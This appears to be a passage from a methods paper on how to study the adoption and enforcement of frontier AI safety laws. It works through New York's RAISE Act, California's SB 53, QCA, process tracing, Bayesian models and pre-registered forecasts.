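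New York shows how hard this condition is to score, because its score depends on whether we use the legislature's decision or the governor's. When the legislature passed the RAISE Act on 12 June 2025, no state had such a law and California's SB 53 did not yet contain its main transparency duties, so the score should be 0. By the time Governor Hochul signed the bill in December, SB 53 had been law for almost three months, which makes the score 1.

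Whether New York is coded 0 or 1, the parsimonious solution is still that a developer's support is sufficient. California had support but no earlier state law to copy, so support alone covers all three adoptions and the new condition drops out. QCA would therefore omit an influence on New York's law that is plain from its text.

An earlier law elsewhere also looks like a stronger condition than it is if the table includes only states that adopted a rule. New York and Illinois both adopted one after California, so the consistency is two out of two. Adding Michigan, Massachusetts and Utah, which did not adopt one, lowers it to two out of five, so the condition is clearly not sufficient for adoption.

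Process tracing does better because it can examine the content of New York's law separately from its existence. Copying explains most of the content, but it is less certain that New York would have had no law without California's SB 53. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says that Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill unless she could replace its text with that of SB 53. This suggests SB 53 gave her an acceptable alternative to a veto. Without it, however, she might have negotiated a weaker bill of her own, and the legislature had passed the original with more than the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto.

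New York's changes to the text it copied from California tell us more about New York than the parts it kept. City & State New York reports that legislators won back the 72-hour deadline, obtained a new oversight office and required developers to explain how they will "handle" risks, rather than how they will "approach" them, as in California. Researchers studying what makes a state's rules stricter could treat these changes as partly independent evidence, because copying California does not explain them.

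It is harder to say why Hochul chose California's text. She may have thought it a good law, wanted to satisfy the companies or hoped to avoid a fight with Washington. Starke accepts that tracing a policy to its source often cannot separate such motives. Phillips-Robins and Singer suspect that she wanted to limit opposition from industry, but note that she gave no public explanation. Finding the same text in another state's law would not settle the question, though her office's drafts and its correspondence with developers might.

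## Research designs that combine evidence within and across jurisdictions

Researchers can learn more from the same few jurisdictions by combining QCA with process tracing, dividing jurisdictions into smaller units, or stating in advance what they expect to find in future cases.

### Using the QCA result to choose cases

*Combining QCA and Process Tracing in Set-Theoretic Multi-Method Research* (Schneider and Rohlfing 2013) explains how to choose cases for process tracing once QCA has produced a formula. It sorts the cases by whether each has the combination in the formula and whether the outcome occurred. The table sorts cases this way for the claim that a leading developer's support is sufficient for adoption.

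| Type of case | Support | Adopted | Episodes | What to look for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | Yes | Yes | California 2025, New York, Illinois | Evidence that support helped the bill pass |
| Deviant for consistency | Yes | No | None | A missing condition that stopped the bill |
| Deviant for coverage | No | Yes | EU, South Korea | Another route to adoption |
| Individually irrelevant | No | No | California 2024, Canada, Japan, UK, US Congress, China | Nothing alone, but useful in a pair |

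California's SB 53 is the best typical case because New York and Illinois borrowed from it. A second typical case would help show whether the same process operated elsewhere, and Illinois is a better choice than New York because New York's score for support is contested. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill after opposing similar ones, so the study should examine why the company changed its position.

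A deviant case for consistency would be the most useful, but the table has none. Schneider and Rohlfing show how to use one with data on the trade policies of 61 Latin American governments. Governments with a weak manufacturing sector and no economic contraction nearly always liberalised trade gradually. Bolivia did so in 1989–93 but not in 1971–78, although both conditions were present in both periods. The earlier government faced fewer constraints on its power, so it could liberalise quickly. When Schneider and Rohlfing added that condition and ran QCA again, the exception disappeared. The example shows the procedure well, but two governments almost twenty years apart differ in many ways, and a researcher can usually find some condition that removes a single exception.

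For a deviant case for coverage, the researcher returns to the truth table and picks a partner from the same row with the opposite outcome. The EU's partners are Japan and Britain. The drafts of the AI Act suggest that a missing condition is having a binding AI bill before the legislature when ChatGPT appeared. The EU had one, and Japan and Britain did not. That condition doesn't explain why South Korea adopted a rule and its partner, Canada, did not, because Canada had a bill too. The researcher would first check whether Canada's bill had the votes to pass before it lapsed.

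The scores of the two California bills differ only in support and adoption, so the bills could serve as a matched pair. However, Schneider and Rohlfing recommend such pairs only for necessary conditions, and support is not one, as the EU and South Korea show. The pair can still help with a narrower question, whether SB 53 would have become law without Anthropic's endorsement. The evidence on Governor Newsom's decisions suggests that milder duties explain its adoption better than the endorsement does. If strictness were added to the table, the bills would differ in two conditions, and comparing them would no longer isolate the effect of support.

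Clarke (2020), in *Logical Constraints*, objects that QCA's algebra does not allow for counterfactuals. The question about Anthropic's endorsement is a counterfactual, so the answer has to come from the process tracing. That answer applies only to cases that followed the same route, so even a thorough study of SB 53 cannot explain the EU's rule.

### Putting both kinds of evidence into one model

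In *Integrated Inferences*, Humphreys and Jacobs combine evidence from within and across cases in a single Bayesian model. The researcher specifies which variables can affect which others, assigns starting probabilities and enters the data available for each case. Some cases may have only scores, while others also have documents or interviews. The model returns probabilities for claims about single cases and about the whole population.

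The book's simplest example can be applied to SB 53 and the Illinois law. Suppose each episode is equally likely to be one of four kinds: support leads to adoption, support prevents it, the bill passes either way, or it fails either way. The probability that support was decisive in both episodes is 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. Both bills had support and passed, which leaves two possible kinds for each and raises the probability to 1/4. Now suppose a clue, such as a memo about the endorsement, always exists if support was decisive and exists half the time if it was not. Finding the clue in one episode raises the probability to 1/3, and finding it in both raises it to 4/9.

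In this version, researchers cannot learn anything about Illinois by studying California. The full method lets them do so by treating the share of each kind of episode as unknown. Suppose support was decisive in either 80 or 20 per cent of all episodes in which a supported bill passed, and the two shares are equally probable. The table shows what searching for the same clue in California would add.

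| Claim | Before the search | Clue found | Clue not found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support was decisive in California | 50% | 67% | 0% |
| Support is decisive in 80% of such episodes | 50% | 60% | 20% |
| Support was decisive in another, unstudied episode | 50% | 56% | 32% |

Finding the clue in California raises the probability that the explanation holds in the unstudied episode by only six percentage points, while not finding it lowers that probability by 18 points. A search that could prove the explanation wrong is therefore more useful here than another piece of mildly favourable evidence.

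The calculation assumes that the episodes are independent, but those in the three American states are not. Dropping that assumption makes the model much larger. In *Integrated Inferences*, a model with three yes-or-no variables and two cases that can influence each other has more than four billion possible response patterns for the outcome alone. A simpler model of influence between neighbours works reasonably well in the book, but it uses 100 simulated observations.

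Studying cases more deeply can still be far more informative than adding more cases. *Going Wide, Going Deep*, a later chapter, starts with 2,000 cases in which a condition and an outcome match perfectly, though a third factor might explain both. Adding another 2,000 such cases barely changes the estimated effect, from 0.86 to 0.88, or its uncertainty. Measuring the third factor in only 20 of the original cases, and finding it unrelated to either, raises the estimate to 0.98 and almost eliminates the uncertainty. A study of AI rules could similarly check whether milder duties explain both developers' support for a rule and its adoption.

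However, the model's conclusions depend on assumptions as well as data. In *Mixing methods*, Humphreys and Jacobs simulate 2,000 cases in which a condition causes the outcome through an intermediate step. If the model allows hidden common causes everywhere, observing the intermediate step in a case leaves the probability that the condition caused the outcome at 50 per cent. If the researcher knows that the condition was randomly assigned, the same observation puts the probability at 86 per cent. Endorsements from AI companies aren't randomly assigned, so the researcher has to argue for other assumptions, which a critic may reasonably reject.

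### Bills in state legislatures

American state legislatures offer many more cases of adoption. Their members introduced 1,208 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 144 of them, according to MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy*. A researcher can record whether each bill was enacted, along with its sponsor's party, economic conditions and companies' positions, and then estimate how each of these factors is related to a bill's chances of enactment.

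Some studies already compare US states. *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) found less AI policymaking where unemployment and inflation were rising. It also found that Democrats and liberals were more likely to support consumer protection bills. *Regulating AI* (2026) cites a finding that states with AI committees were more likely to pass consumer protection laws, though a state may set up a committee because it already wants to legislate.

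Most of these bills have little to do with catastrophic risk. MultiState counts only a handful of AI safety bills per session, and IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* reports that the Massachusetts bill reproduces California's text. Researchers can therefore use the 1,208 bills to learn what helps an AI bill pass, but to apply the findings to frontier safety bills, they have to assume that the same factors help those bills pass.

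Failures are also hard to code. *AI Watermarking* (2026) examined 43 American and European measures on labelling AI content, of which seven became law. Most of the others failed because the legislative session ended. Some of these might have passed with another month, so a study should distinguish a lapsed bill from one that lost a vote. It should also leave out legislatures that did not meet, such as those of Montana, Nevada, North Dakota and Texas in 2026, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Key Takeaways on Proposed State AI and Privacy Laws* (2026).

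For a national government, state bills are most useful on questions about ordinary legislative politics, such as whether companies' support matters more before or after a committee vote. They provide little evidence about market size or international rivalry, because all fifty states share one national market and one foreign policy. States also legislate under the threat that Congress will override them, which a national parliament does not face.

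### Records of each developer and each duty

A study of compliance can use one developer's performance of one duty in one period as its unit of analysis. For example, a record might cover whether a company published a risk report with a new model. It would include when the duty applied, what the company did, the evidence for it and whether an authority checked. With enough of these records, researchers could see which duties companies neglect and whether companies comply better when an outsider checks their work.

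The number of records will grow quickly. Crowell & Moring says a handful of models exceed the 10^26 threshold today, but analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Records from the same company are not independent, though. Five developers with four duties each would provide 20 records, but if the correlation between a company's results on any two duties is 0.5, those records carry only about as much information as eight independent ones.

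These records show compliance more easily than a law's effect, because every leading developer is subject to several laws. Comparing models from the same company would help. If a company publishes equally detailed reports for models above and below California's training-compute threshold, the threshold probably does not explain the reports. The EU's lower threshold complicates this test because it may cover models that fall below California's, and outsiders would need reliable compute figures. Much of the evidence on incidents is also confidential, so an authority could do this research better than a university.

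The European Commission enforces the EU's duties on general-purpose models centrally, so researchers do not have 27 national enforcement records to compare. EU member states therefore do not provide extra cases in the way that American states do.

### Forecasts published in advance

In all these designs, the researcher usually knows the outcome before choosing the conditions. A forecast avoids this problem because the researcher publishes the codebook, the scores and the claimed combination now, then checks them against what governments do from 2027 on.

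The claim about developers' support could become a forecast that a frontier AI safety bill will become law within twelve months if a leading developer publicly backs it before its first floor vote. Only support before that vote counts, because companies sometimes endorse bills that are about to pass. Two people should score the support before the vote. The claim doesn't imply a forecast for bills without support.

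Enforcement needs a separate forecast. For example, researchers might predict that an authority with technical staff and the power to demand information will issue an order or fine against a named developer within two years of gaining its powers. For the European Commission, that period would end in August 2028.

If each forecast had an even chance of being right by luck, the probability of getting all *n* right would be (1/2)^*n*. That is 6.25 per cent for four forecasts and 3.1 per cent for five, so a perfect record needs at least five forecasts to pass the usual 5 per cent test. A record with any mistakes needs more than five.

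| Wrong forecasts allowed | Record needed for a 5% test | Record needed for a 1% test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 of 5 | 7 of 7 |
| 1 | 7 of 8 | 10 of 11 |
| 2 | 9 of 11 | 12 of 14 |
| 3 | 10 of 13 | 14 of 17 |

Getting at least ten of 13 predictions right is a better target for a theory than getting five of five. A theory whose predictions are right 80 per cent of the time has only a 33 per cent chance of getting five of five, but about a 75 per cent chance of getting at least ten of 13.

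An even chance of being right is often too low a standard for judging forecasts. Le, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs*, tested language models on 99 AI bills, 38 of which had passed. A rule based only on whether a bill was a US federal one had a balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates for adopted and failed bills) of 0.86. A model that read the bill's text scored 0.80. If a simple rival rule is right 86 per cent of the time, a perfect record is persuasive only after 20 forecasts.

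The best system, which used several AI agents, scored 0.96, but for 64 per cent of the bills it used models trained after the decision. Their training data may have included the results, which is a good reason to test forecasts on decisions not yet made.

The difficulty of forecasting also depends on what one predicts. Only 12 per cent of state AI bills passed in 2025, so correctly picking two newly introduced bills that will pass would already be impressive. A bill with a developer's backing and a scheduled floor vote is much more likely to pass. Researchers who publish a forecast should therefore state the baseline it has to beat, such as "every bill that has passed one chamber will become law".

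### Whether old cases will still matter

AI may change too fast for this test. Three supported bills became law between September 2025 and July 2026. At three a year, testing 13 forecasts would take more than four years, and by then there may be many more frontier developers, each with less influence over legislators. OpenAI's change of position also shows how quickly the meaning of a condition can change.

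The objection is right if cases lose their relevance fast enough. Suppose that three new cases arrive each year and every case keeps half its weight from one year to the next. The total weight approaches 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 6 cases, which is enough for a test that needs five. If a case keeps only a quarter of its weight, the total never exceeds four, so the test never has enough cases. To reach five, cases must keep more than 40 per cent of their weight each year. Counting an old case as a fraction of a new one is crude, but it shows how fast the field would have to change to make the test pointless.

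Testing forecasts based on old cases is useful even if those cases are outdated, because a run of failed forecasts would at least show that they no longer apply. Researchers can add forecasts that resolve sooner, such as which companies will register in New York by 1 January 2027 or whether South Korea will issue a fine within a year of its grace period ending. Each set of forecasts should have an expiry date and a list of events that would void it, including a federal law that overrides state laws.
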